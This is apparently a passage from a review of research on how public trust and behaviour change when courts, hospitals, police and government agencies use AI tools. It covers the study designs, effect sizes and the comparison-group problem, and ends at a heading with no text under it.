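For *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 US adults through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision, with about 300 Black, 300 Hispanic and 300 White participants in each half. Each participant read one of three vignettes, in which the judge relied fully on their own expertise, used both their expertise and an AI tool, or relied fully on the AI tool.

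Participants then picked words from a list that fitted the vignette and answered questions about legitimacy and procedural justice on scales from 1 to 5. The word score adds a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and subtracts one for each negative word, such as "biased".

| The judge relied on | Legitimacy | Procedural justice | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
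| Expertise and AI | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

All three measures fell with each step towards AI, and the drops are very unlikely to be due to chance. The drops in legitimacy are small, though. The judge who relied fully on AI scored 0.18 points lower than the judge who relied on expertise, or about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). The judge who used both AI and expertise scored 0.08 points lower, or 0.2 standard deviations. The word score fell much further, by about 1.2 standard deviations for the judge who relied fully on AI.

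The wording of the questions probably explains much of this contrast. Only the first legitimacy question was about the decision in the vignette. The other six were about judges in general, such as "Judges are fair and impartial", and reading about one judge gives people little reason to change their minds about all of them. If the seven questions count equally and only the first score changed, it must have dropped by about 1.3 points to lower the average by 0.18. In that case, people thought a lot less of the judge who left the decision to AI, but hardly any less of judges in general.

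Fine and colleagues report that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. But Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings across all three vignettes taken together, including the one without AI (3.30, against 3.21 for White and 3.19 for Hispanic participants). The drop in legitimacy when the judge used AI did not differ significantly between the groups. The drop in perceived procedural justice did vary by group, but how it varied depended on whether the case was about bail or sentencing, which makes it harder to interpret. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that Black Americans welcome AI as a check on biased judges.

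Participants also rated how much they trusted AI tools in the justice system and how much they thought judges trusted those tools. Each extra point of trust they attributed to judges was associated with about 0.38 more points of their own trust among White participants and about 0.64 among Black participants. A smaller online survey of 150 people found the same link, but the trust people attributed to judges explained less than 5% of the variation in their own.

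Fine and colleagues conclude that judges' endorsement plays a critical role in shaping public trust in AI. The data don't show this, because the experiment didn't randomly vary whether participants were told that judges trust AI. People who like AI may assume that judges like it too. Testing the claim would take another experiment that varied only the judges' opinion of the tool.

A smaller experiment suggests that approval falls more readily than legitimacy. In an honours thesis, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Trial Courts*, Zellner (2025) showed 519 US adults a vignette about a judge who either used an AI sentencing tool or did not. The judge who used AI got significantly lower approval, but only some measures of legitimacy and procedural fairness fell. This makes sense, since people often disapprove of a judge's methods without doubting the court's right to decide.

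*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which some of 1,559 Pakistani judges were randomly given a real AI assistant. Appeals fell slightly, but the data came from judges, platform logs, court records and written opinions, not from litigants or the public.

### Four kinds of American institution

The broadest comparison of institutions predates ChatGPT. For *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) used Google Surveys to ask separate samples of US adults one question each, in four waves between July 2020 and April 2021. Some respondents rated how much they trusted the people in charge of American hospitals to do what is best for society. Others answered the same question about American hospitals "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Collins and Jones did the same for police precincts,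 companies and government agencies, with between 730 and 873 answers to each version.

| Institution | Trust, AI not mentioned (1–7) | Trust, "that use AI" (1–7) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

Trust in the police fell from above the scale's midpoint of 4 to below it, while trust in hospitals stayed just above it. All four changes were statistically significant, including the rise for government agencies, which Collins and Jones call "puzzling".

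They suggest that Americans may trust their government even less than they trust AI. The figures fit this idea fairly well. Suppose people rate an institution that uses AI by averaging their trust in the institution with their trust in AI, and that their trust in AI is about 3.2. The ratings would then be 3.9 for the police, 3.5 for companies, 3.8 for hospitals and 3.1 for government agencies. The observed ratings were within about 0.2 points of these, and the rule correctly predicts a small rise for government. Four ratings are too few to prove the rule, especially since it was fitted to them afterwards. But if it is roughly right, using AI lowers trust most in the institutions that people trust most, because their ratings start furthest above AI's.

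Collins and Jones also tested how people react when the police and companies use other tools, to check whether any new tool lowers trust. AI lowered trust in the police the most, by 0.80 points, compared with 0.55 for machine learning algorithms, 0.51 for implicit bias training, and 0.21 for smartphone apps, which was not a significant drop. For companies, implicit bias training lowered trust slightly more than AI did. They did not test the other tools for hospitals or government agencies, so part of the 0.36-point drop for hospitals could be a reaction to any unfamiliar tool.

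The wording is also a problem. "Hospitals that use Artificial Intelligence systems" describes a subset of hospitals, so some respondents may have pictured a different kind of hospital instead of their own with some software added. The phrase now covers most US hospitals. A patient who doesn't know that could rate "hospitals" and "hospitals that use AI" quite differently even though they are mostly the same places, and the gap between the ratings would depend on the patient underestimating AI use.

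### Police use of AI

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (online 2023, print 2025), Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked whether people's views of police AI depend on which agency uses it and for what. The pollster Data for Progress surveyed 4,198 US adults between November 2021 and January 2022. The team registered its hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to search for a positive result later.

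Each respondent read one of eight vignettes. The agency in the vignette was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI, and the AI either predicted where crime would occur or reviewed cases for signs of police misconduct. Half of the vignettes added that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. All eight mentioned that some researchers and non-profit organisations worry about errors and privacy.

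Respondents trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat more willing to pay higher taxes for the sheriff's tool (by 0.14 points) and to share personal data with it (0.12). Support for using the tool barely differed between the two agencies (0.07) and was slightly below neutral for both.

The other two factors made no difference overall. People were about as favourable to AI used to monitor the public as to AI used to monitor the police. They were also no more wary when an agency admitted that it lacked the expertise to use the tool fully. This is worrying, because people who ignore such an admission are unlikely to notice when a police force is using AI badly. The null results are useful because the sample was large and the team had predicted both effects. They don't rule out differences within groups, and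 Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to predictive policing, relative to misconduct reviews.

Because every respondent read about AI, the experiment can't show whether using AI raises or lowers trust in the police. It also doesn't establish that people prefer local over federal use of AI, since they might trust a sheriff more than the FBI regardless of AI. The partisan differences are consistent with this. Most US sheriffs identify as Republican, and Republicans gave the sheriff 0.64 points more trust than the FBI, while strong Democrats gave the sheriff 0.09 points less. Adding a sheriff and an FBI office without AI would have separated opinions of the agencies from opinions of their use of AI.

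### Tax, welfare and bail in Britain

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, also registered their plan in advance. They recruited 1,201 UK adults through Prolific and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three vignettes in random order, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment, and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each.

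The vignettes came in five versions. One described people doing the work as they do now. Another described AI handling routine tasks and listed the benefits. The other three repeated the benefits and each added a different risk: that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, that nobody could properly challenge the AI's decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

Participants then rated how much they trusted the government, how much they felt the country was losing control over important decisions, and how much they felt anonymous forces controlled their lives. They also said whether the state should use more or less AI.

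Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised the feeling of losing control over the government from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7. The share who wanted the state to use more AI fell from 45.4% to 23%, which Wuttke and colleagues take to mean that the vignette had largely satisfied the demand for AI.

Reading about any of the three risks reversed the gain in trust and left it lower than trust in human officials. It also raised people's sense of lost control to between 5.36 and 5.43. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about a risk wanted less AI. The three risks had similar effects, and the pattern held for tax, welfare and bail.

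Much of the increase in trust may come from the promised benefits rather than from AI. People who read about AI were also promised better service, while people who read about human officials read about the present arrangements. Trust might have risen just as much if people had read about an office that hired more staff and halved its waiting times. One of the two trust statements was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which is close to the benefits promised in the vignette. If that statement accounted for the whole increase, agreement with it would have risen by a full point, and people's belief that the government acts in their interests would not have changed.

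Reading about the AI and its benefits accounted for 0.36 of the 1.29-point rise in the feeling of lost control, and the warning about dependence accounted for the other 0.93. What people hear about the terms on which a government uses AI seems to matter more than whether it uses AI. But no group read that a human-run office was opaque or impossible to challenge. That description, which the Dutch parents who had to repay their childcare benefits would recognise, might have frightened participants almost as much as the warning did.

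### What makes the effects larger or smaller

Using AI as one source lowers people's opinion of a judge less than handing it the decision. In the experiment by Fine and colleagues, adding AI to the judge's expertise caused 28% of the fall in the word score, and removing the judge's expertise caused the other 72%. The two drops in legitimacy were closer in size, at 0.08 and 0.10 points. Several participants wrote that AI could guide a judge but should not settle the outcome.

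People may object to a judge handing over the decision as much as to the use of AI. A judge who signed whatever a law clerk wrote would presumably also lose some respect, but Fine and colleagues did not include a vignette about such a judge. If that judge scored as badly as the judge who relied on AI, the objection would be to judges not doing their job, and courts could address it by showing that their judges do.

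People's views also depend on the stage at which a judge uses software. In a 2021 online survey in Lithuania, 269 people chose how much automation would best ensure a fair verdict at each of four stages of a ruling: finding information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. About 40% chose a middle level for finding information, but only 17% to 21% did so for the other stages, where low levels were more popular. The survey wasn't an experiment, and its participants came partly from Facebook groups and legal news readers. Still, its results are consistent with those from the United States and with federal judges' reports that they use AI mostly for research.

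The experiments only partly support the idea that people mind AI more when the stakes are higher. Fine and colleagues found that people chose harsher words for a judge who used AI in sentencing than in bail, but perceived legitimacy fell by about as much in both. They also cite earlier work in which people were more favourable to AI for less discretionary tasks, such as setting fines and fees. In Britain, the effects were similar for tax returns and for bail, although a mistake about bail can put someone in jail. The British vignettes described AI doing routine work in all three areas, which may have made the stakes look more alike than they are.

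People seem to extend their trust in an institution to its software, judging by the gap between the sheriff and the FBI. But a trusted institution can also lose more by adopting AI, as the police did in the survey by Collins and Jones. A court with a good reputation might therefore still be rated higher than a distrusted agency after both announce that they use AI, even if the court's rating drops more.

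The effect of winning or losing is the least studied. Fine and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to see algorithmic decisions as legitimate when the result was favourable, but none of the experiments here varied whether someone won or lost. On Tyler's account, the process should matter more than the result. But a tenant who wins a case may never ask how the judge wrote the ruling, while the losing landlord may look for reasons to doubt it and learn that the judge used AI. If so, an average effect would understate the reaction of those who lose, the people a court most needs to persuade.

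### What the comparison group already believes

The experiments have a flaw that matters especially for studying mistaken beliefs. Researchers tell one group that an institution uses AI and tell a comparison group nothing about AI. But some people who are told nothing already think that hospitals or courts use it, and researchers rarely measure how many.

*Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a survey of 313 patients of a US public hospital, found that 43% had heard of AI that diagnoses disease and 47% had heard of AI that summarises medical records. Only 5% of those invited replied, and patients who have heard of a use may not believe that their own hospital has adopted it. Even so, many patients in a comparison group drawn from this sample would already have heard of AI being used in medicine.

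This makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of believing. Suppose that everyone in an experiment would rate a court the same without AI, and that believing it uses AI changes a person's rating by a fixed amount. A group's average rating is then the starting level plus the share who believe, multiplied by that amount. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the starting level and leaves:

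observed effect = (belief in the told group − belief in the comparison group) × effect of believing

For example, only 90% of the told group might believe that the court uses AI, because a few people skim or doubt the vignette, while 40% of the comparison group believe it without being told. If the told group rates the court 0.25 points lower than the comparison group does, the effect of believing is −0.25 ÷ (0.9 − 0.4), or −0.5 points, which is twice the difference between the groups.

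The table shows what researchers would observe if believing that AI was used always lowered ratings by 0.5 points and 90% of the group told about AI use believed it, but the share who believed it in the comparison group varied.

| Share of comparison group who already believe | Observed effect |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.45 |
| 20% | −0.35 |
| 40% | −0.25 |
| 60% | −0.15 |
| 80% | −0.05 |

The observed effect shrinks as more people learn about AI, even though nobody in the example has become more comfortable with it. A researcher who repeats an old experiment and finds a smaller drop could easily mistake growing awareness for growing acceptance. Detecting a drop of 0.15 also takes about nine times as many participants as detecting one of 0.45, so an experiment that finds no drop may have had too few participants.

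Different prior beliefs about which institutions already use AI could also distort comparisons between them. In the survey by Collins and Jones, the police lost 0.80 points and hospitals 0.36, so AI looks more than twice as damaging to the police. But if 10% of respondents already thought that the police used AI, 50% already thought that hospitals did, and the wording raised both shares to 90%, the effect of believing would be −1.0 for the police and −0.9 for hospitals. These shares are hypothetical. Nobody measured the real ones, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference between police and hospitals comes from prior beliefs.

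Survey data narrow the possible effects only a little. If patients in a comparison group thought about the doctor in a vignette as Pew's respondents did about their own providers, the share who believed the doctor used AI could be as low as 16%, if the unsure count as not believing, or as high as 62%, if they all lean towards yes. If 90% of the told group believed it, an observed drop of 0.25 points would then imply that believing has an effect of between −0.34 and −0.89 points.

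### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that the vignette changes ratings only by changing the belief that AI is in use, but it will often change other beliefs too. Hearing that a clinic uses AI might make it seem rich, modern or short of staff, and the benefits described in the British vignettes plainly changed more than one belief. Careful wording can limit the problem. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking*, an experiment on family doctors in China, gave the doctor the same description in every version, including 15 years of experience, so that AI use would not change how competent the doctor looked on paper.

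A vignette can also act as a reminder. A participant may already believe that the court uses AI but not think of it while rating the court's fairness, so mentioning AI could lower the rating without changing any belief. In the extreme case, both groups are equally likely to believe that the court uses AI, so the formula predicts no difference in their ratings, but the researchers observe one anyway. If such reminders were common, the calculated effect of believing would be too large.

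Treating belief as a yes or no is also a simplification. One reader who learns that a judge "uses AI" may imagine a search tool and another a machine that picks the sentence, and people rated these two uses differently in Fine and colleagues' three vignettes. The 0.9 and 0.4 can stand for average confidence instead of the share of people who believe, but only if equal increases in confidence lower the rating by equal amounts.

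The effect of believing that AI is used may also vary from person to person. In that case the formula gives, at best, the average effect for people whose minds the vignette changed, provided that it didn't make anyone less likely to believe. It leaves out people who believed all along. They may well follow technology and mind AI use less, which would make the public's average reaction milder than the calculation suggests.

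The calculation also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by the difference between the two groups' beliefs. If that difference is 0.5, the margin of error doubles. If it is only 0.1, an observed drop of 0.05, plus or minus 0.05, becomes a drop of 0.5, plus or minus 0.5, which could be anything from zero to a full point.

### Measuring or removing the comparison group's beliefs

Some experiments avoid the problem by telling the comparison group that no AI is involved. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* used advertisements for family doctors, and the comparison version said the doctor "never uses AI" to remove differences in what participants assumed. Fine and colleagues' vignette in which the judge relied fully on expertise probably works in much the same way. If 5% of the participants who read it still suspected AI use, and 95% of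 the other group believed the judge used it, the corrected drop in legitimacy would be 0.20 points instead of 0.18, so prior beliefs can't explain why the effect was so small.

An explicit denial might suggest a principled refusal, or a doctor who is behind the times, because few real doctors advertise that they never use AI. It also changes what the experiment measures. Comparing "uses AI" with "never uses AI" measures the effect of the belief, which is 0.5 points in the worked example. A hospital facing a false rumour needs this figure. Comparing "uses AI" with silence measures roughly what an announcement would do to a public that already half expects AI use. That effect is 0.25 points in the worked example, and it is the figure a hospital needs when deciding whether to announce its AI scribes.

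Researchers can also ask participants whether they think AI was used. In the second experiment of *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants said whether the physician had used no AI, AI for visual support only, or AI for diagnosis as well. Researchers usually ask such questions to check that people read the vignette, but if the comparison group answers too, the answers supply both of the beliefs used in the formula. If the comparison vignette doesn't mention AI, the question should come after the ratings, because asking it earlier would make everyone think about AI.

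In a trial run with 301 people, Wuttke and colleagues measured, in each group, the belief that each warning was supposed to change. The warning about dependence raised agreement that the government could no longer function without AI by 1.57 points. In the main experiment, the same warning raised the feeling of lost control by 1.29 points. If it worked only through that belief, each point of belief added about 0.8 points to the feeling of lost control. The same calculation gives about 1.3 points for the warning about opacity and 1.4 for the warning about decisions that people can't challenge.

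These figures are rough, since they combine two samples, and a warning about opacity probably also makes people doubt that they could appeal. The questions concerned dependence, scrutiny and appeals, rather than whether the government uses AI at all. But if people fear that they can't challenge a decision, an institution can check that fear against its own rules, which makes it more useful to know about than a general dislike of AI.

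The formula also applies to false beliefs. Suppose 30% of the people who use a court wrongly think AI writes its rulings, and this belief lowers a person's rating of the court by 0.5 points. The court's average rating is then 0.15 points lower than it would be if everyone knew the truth. A correction that convinced half the mistaken people would raise the average by only 0.075 points, too little for most surveys to detect, although each person it convinced would rate the court half a point higher.

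## Evidence on compliance and other behaviour

Lower ratings of professionals who use AI matter in practice only if people also act differently. A patient can think slightly less of a doctor who uses AI and still take the prescribed tablets. Researchers can ask people what they would do, observe what they do in an experiment, or examine records of what they did in real clinics, courts and benefit offices. Stated intentions are the weakest evidence, because saying you would appeal or change doctors is easier than doing it. Records are the best evidence of what people did, but they seldom include what people believed about AI. Most of the studies below measured intentions.

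### Following medical advice

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested whether people are less willing to follow the same advice when they think AI helped to write it. Participants read four online exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group was told that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor had revised a chatbot's answers. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them, so only the third group was told the truth.

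In the second of two experiments, with 1,230 UK adults, people were less willing to follow medical advice if they thought AI had played any part in it, even alongside a doctor. The difference was at least 0.31 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, there is about a 59% chance that a random person told the advice came from a doctor alone would be more willing to follow it than a random person told AI was involved, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

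The same experiment included a small test of behaviour. Participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice, and 19.3% did so in the doctor group, 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the group that read about both. Neither difference from the doctor group was significant. With 410 people in each group, though, the AI label could have lowered the true rate by up to about six percentage points or raised it by up to about five. Saving a link also shows curiosity about a service, and someone might try a chatbot without intending to follow its advice.

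Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) came close to a replication in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, and asked whether the patient in the story should take it. On a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes), the average was 3.36 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. The penalty for AI appeared again, but most people still leaned towards following the advice.

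Whether the advice was surprising mattered more than whether it came from AI. Some participants read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. In that scenario, the surprising advice scored 0.41 points lower than the expected advice to seek emergency care, more than twice the penalty for AI. A hospital worried about patients ignoring its AI may do more good by explaining surprising advice, whether or not AI wrote it.

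It isn't clear how much a human check helps. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, an experiment with 879 adults, people had stronger intentions to follow a skin cancer assessment from AI and a dermatologist together than one from AI alone. In their first experiment, Reis and colleagues found no such advantage in ratings of reliability or empathy. People may want a second opinion more for skin cancer than for heartburn, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to tell whether that explains the results.

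Patients might also follow a dentist's instructions but not return. *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* found no significant overall effect of disclosure on people's intention to follow aftercare instructions. But people who knew that AI had generated the video were about 0.35 standard deviations less willing to return to the dentist than people who watched a real person. A study that measured only compliance would miss this difference.

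### Avoiding care and holding back information

Mentioning that a doctor uses AI can make people less willing to book an appointment, even if the AI does only paperwork. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 US adults, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the description didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. The three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another.

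Real patients may find it hard to act on this preference. Nearly three-quarters of US hospitals have AI scribes, so a patient who wanted to avoid AI entirely might have to travel further or wait longer. The experiment didn't ask people to weigh those inconveniences. Its results are more likely to predict behaviour where patients can choose easily, as with a private dentist, than where one hospital serves a whole town.

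Patients who keep their appointments may disclose less when AI is involved. *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* found that people were most willing to disclose information to a human doctor, less willing with a doctor who used AI, and least willing with AI alone. They were also less willing in psychiatry than in the other three specialties, and this difference between specialties was largest when the doctor used AI.

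Some of this reluctance may come from communicating online rather than from dealing with AI. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by online chat and 3.85 with a chatbot. The move from an in-person doctor to an online one therefore accounted for more than half of the gap between the in-person doctor and the chatbot. The remaining difference, between the online doctor and the chatbot, was not statistically significant.

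However, both groups in that comparison gave high ratings when asked, on a seven-point scale, how far they thought they had chatted with "a machine-based agent". The chatbot group averaged 5.92, and the group chatting with a human doctor averaged 5.12. Either the second group thought the question was about the computer, or many of them didn't believe they were chatting with a doctor. If they didn't believe it, they were overestimating AI use, and the experiment understates how much people's belief that they are talking to an AI reduces disclosure.

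Evidence from people who have experienced AI scribes is closer to real care, but it is still self-reported. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who said they had experienced one. With a scribe listening, 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor what they said about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. For a routine physical examination, 63.1% said they would behave no differently. The patients were volunteers from a paid research app and mostly college graduates, so the percentages may not apply to other patients.

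Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. Seven described patients who held back or asked the doctor to turn the scribe off. Doctors can hardly notice when a patient leaves out something like how much they drink, though they can notice an objection. But ten of the 17 said that the scribe helped them to listen, and one reported that mental health patients felt "more heard". The scribe could therefore lead some patients to reveal less and others to reveal more.

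### Attendance after AI eye screening

The best records of real behaviour come from screening for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies from the United States, Rwanda, Thailand and China. Patients screened with AI assistance were 1.89 times as likely to attend a follow-up appointment as patients in the usual system (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03).

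This does not necessarily contradict the experiments, because the screening programmes changed much more than who read the scans. Patients in the AI group also got text reminders in Thailand and, in one American study, phone calls from staff to arrange the appointment. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports on an American trial in which 16 of 25 young people (64%) completed follow-up after the AI detected eye disease, against 18 of 83 (22%) who received a routine referral. The 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the 83 knew only that they were due for a check. People would probably respond to such news whether it came from a doctor or a machine.

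A trial in Rwanda came closest to separating these effects. AI assessed every patient's images to decide who needed a referral. The researchers randomly gave some patients the AI result immediately, while the others waited three to five days for a person to grade the images. Attendance was 51.5% in the immediate group and 39.6% in the other. If knowing about the AI discouraged anyone from attending, the faster result more than offset that. But the trial didn't vary patients' beliefs about AI separately from the timing, so it doesn't measure the effect of those beliefs.

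### Challenging a decision

People might not contest a decision made by software because they don't know whom to blame, or they might fight it harder because they distrust it. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,000 US adults in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. In one scenario, an employer rejected a well-qualified job applicant. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's claim for unemployment benefits as possible fraud and refused it. Each respondent was randomly assigned to read about a decision made by a human or by AI, then said what they would do.

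Among people who thought the benefits process was unfair, 87.2% said they would probably complain or appeal if AI had made the decision, compared with 79.8% if officials had. They were also more willing to join a class action after an AI decision (61.1% compared with 55.8%), but not significantly more willing to file their own lawsuit. For the job application, only willingness to join a class action differed significantly. Treyger and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't discourage people from challenging decisions and may make them slightly more likely to do so.

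The effect on benefit appeals could be much larger than that. The percentages cover only people who thought the process was unfair, who were about 70% of those who read about AI and 41.5% of those who read about officials. So 61% of the whole AI group both thought the process unfair and said they would appeal, compared with 33% of the human group. If nobody else would appeal, AI nearly doubles the number of appeals. If everybody else would, the totals are 91% and 92%, and AI makes almost no difference. The true effect must lie somewhere between, since an eligible person might well appeal even if the process seemed fair.

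The answers also predict behaviour only loosely. In the AI group, 87.2% said they would probably appeal and 23.8% said they would probably do nothing. These shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% said both. Real appeals are much rarer. In 2024, patients appealed only 11.5% of the care requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied. The comparison is rough because many of those patients may have accepted the denial as correct, but few people who say they would appeal have dealt with the paperwork.

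### Performing for an imagined machine

The strongest evidence that beliefs about AI change behaviour concerns how people describe themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examines people under assessment, such as job applicants. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse is a professor, people who know that AI will assess them try to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they believe AI values this most. The research comprised twelve studies with 13,342 participants, including real job applications and controlled online experiments (University of St. Gallen, *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*).

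These participants changed what they presented to an assessor, which is stronger evidence than statements about what they would do. Their behaviour depended on believing that AI was the assessor and that AI favours analytical people. Either belief could be wrong, since an employer might use software only to sort applications by date, or might have tuned it to select for warmth.

Similar behaviour in a public institution could change the evidence it uses to make decisions. Someone applying for a disability benefit who wrongly thinks software will read the form might list their diagnoses but leave out how they manage on a bad day, which is what the official most needs to know. The claim could then fail partly because of that false belief. This extrapolates from Goergen and colleagues' study of assessment, but a benefit office could test it cheaply by telling some applicants that an official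 will read their form and comparing their answers with those of other applicants.

### Deterring fraud and deterring rightful claims

People who overestimate a tax or benefit office's AI may think it catches every cheat. This belief could reduce fraud at no cost to the office, but it could also frighten people out of claiming money they are entitled to. None of the studies above tested either effect, so what follows is a worked example.

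Suppose a person could save £1,000 in tax by hiding some income, but would have to pay the tax and a £1,000 fine if the tax office found out. If they believe the chance of detection is p, their expected gain from cheating is 1,000 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, so cheating looks profitable if p is below 50%.

Suppose that an eligible person could claim £1,200 in benefits. Applying takes £100 worth of time and trouble, and a false accusation of fraud would cost them the benefit and another £4,000 in debt and distress. If q is the perceived chance of a false accusation, the expected gain from claiming is 1,200 × (1 − q) − 4,000 × q − 100. The claim looks worthwhile only if q is below about 21%.

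| What people believe | p | Gain from cheating | q | Gain from a rightful claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check a few cases | 5% | £900 | 5% | £840 |
| AI checks everything and is accurate | 60% | −£200 | 5% | £840 |
| AI checks everything and often errs | 60% | −£200 | 30% | −£460 |

Believing that an AI system is accurate deters only cheats, while believing that it is powerful and error-prone deters honest people too. The RAND answers suggest that people find the error-prone system easier to imagine. After reading about the refused benefits, 72.4% of the AI group agreed that the process may lead to too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56.1% of the human group. This fear has some basis. Treyger and colleagues note that Michigan's fraud software, MiDAS, produced thousands of false fraud findings between 2013 and 2015.

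If claims fall after rumours spread about a fraud-detecting AI, an agency could easily mistake a loss of entitled claimants for a drop in fraud, because the saving looks the same either way.

People don't usually calculate expected gains, and on Tyler's account fear of punishment isn't the main reason they obey. If the AI they imagine makes the agency seem less legitimate, some people may become less honest in ways software can't check. Deterrence may also fade as people cheat without consequences and tell their friends.

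### What happens while people don't know

Underestimating AI use has almost the opposite pattern. Patients who don't know about an AI scribe have no reason to censor themselves because of it, and claimants who don't know about a risk score can't fear it. Compliance doesn't change until people find out, and may then fall further than if they had known from the start.

The Censuswide answers on trust (34% would lose some if told in advance, 48% if they found out afterwards) give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that everyone who loses trust stops following advice, which is certainly too pessimistic, and that 30% of the patients who don't yet know find out each year. Then 14% of all patients would have stopped following advice after one year, 32% after three years and 36% after four. If the provider had told everyone at the start, 34% would have stopped, so not telling patients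 leads to a larger loss only from the fourth year.

A manager who looked at a year or two of attendance figures could therefore conclude that not telling patients about the AI works. The figures would not show that patients had lost the chance to object, or that all of them could find out on the same day from a newspaper story. No study reviewed here has followed real patients after they found out, so the evidence for a fall in attendance is still only what people say they would do.

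### What a field test would need

The table gives the strongest evidence for each kind of behaviour in the studies above.

| Behaviour | Evidence | Result when people think AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Following medical advice | Intentions | Slightly less willing |
| Saving a link to an advice service | Behaviour in an experiment | No significant difference |
| Booking or returning to a doctor or dentist | Intentions | Less willing |
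| Telling a doctor sensitive things | Intentions and doctors' reports | Less open, at least for some patients |
| Attending an eye referral | Real attendance | Higher, but belief not tested |
| Appealing a refused benefit | Intentions | As willing or more |
| Describing oneself to an assessor | Behaviour in experiments and real applications | More analytical |
| Paying fines, reporting income, claiming benefits | None | Unknown |

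A field test would have to change what people believe without lying to them or changing the service. A benefit office that doesn't use AI to decide claims could write to a random half of its claimants to tell them so. A hospital that uses AI scribes could tell half its patients now and the other half six months later. Both groups would need to have the same software, waiting times and reminders, unlike the groups in the eye screening studies.

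The researchers would then ask a sample from each half what they believe, preferably after measuring people's behaviour. They would measure it from records of prescriptions collected, appointments kept, appeals lodged and fines paid on time.

Such a test would have to be large. Suppose that 80% of patients attend their follow-up appointments, that believing that AI is used lowers a patient's chance of attending by five percentage points, and that a letter raises the share who believe it from 40% to 60%. The letter then lowers attendance by only one point (0.2 × 5). By the usual rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01², or 25,600 patients, for an 80% chance of detecting this drop. If the letter raised the share to 90%, about 4,100 patients in each group would be enough. Either test would be feasible for a large hospital system but not for a single clinic.

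To learn whether rumours of AI deter people from making rightful claims, an agency would have to write to people who appear eligible but haven't claimed, because its claim files don't include them. It would also have to audit a random sample of claims to tell fraud from honest mistakes. To find out whether patients withhold information, researchers could collect anonymous questionnaires about drinking or drug use from patients who know about the AI scribe and patients who don't, then compare the totals with those in the medical notes. A wider gap among patients who know about the scribe would be evidence that they had held back.

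## Experiments on how institutions disclose AI use

A hospital that already uses AI scribes has to decide what to tell its patients. The most useful experiments for that decision keep the AI use the same and vary only what people are told about it. In these experiments, people often trust someone less after learning that they used AI, even though the public wants AI use to be disclosed.

### Telling people or saying nothing

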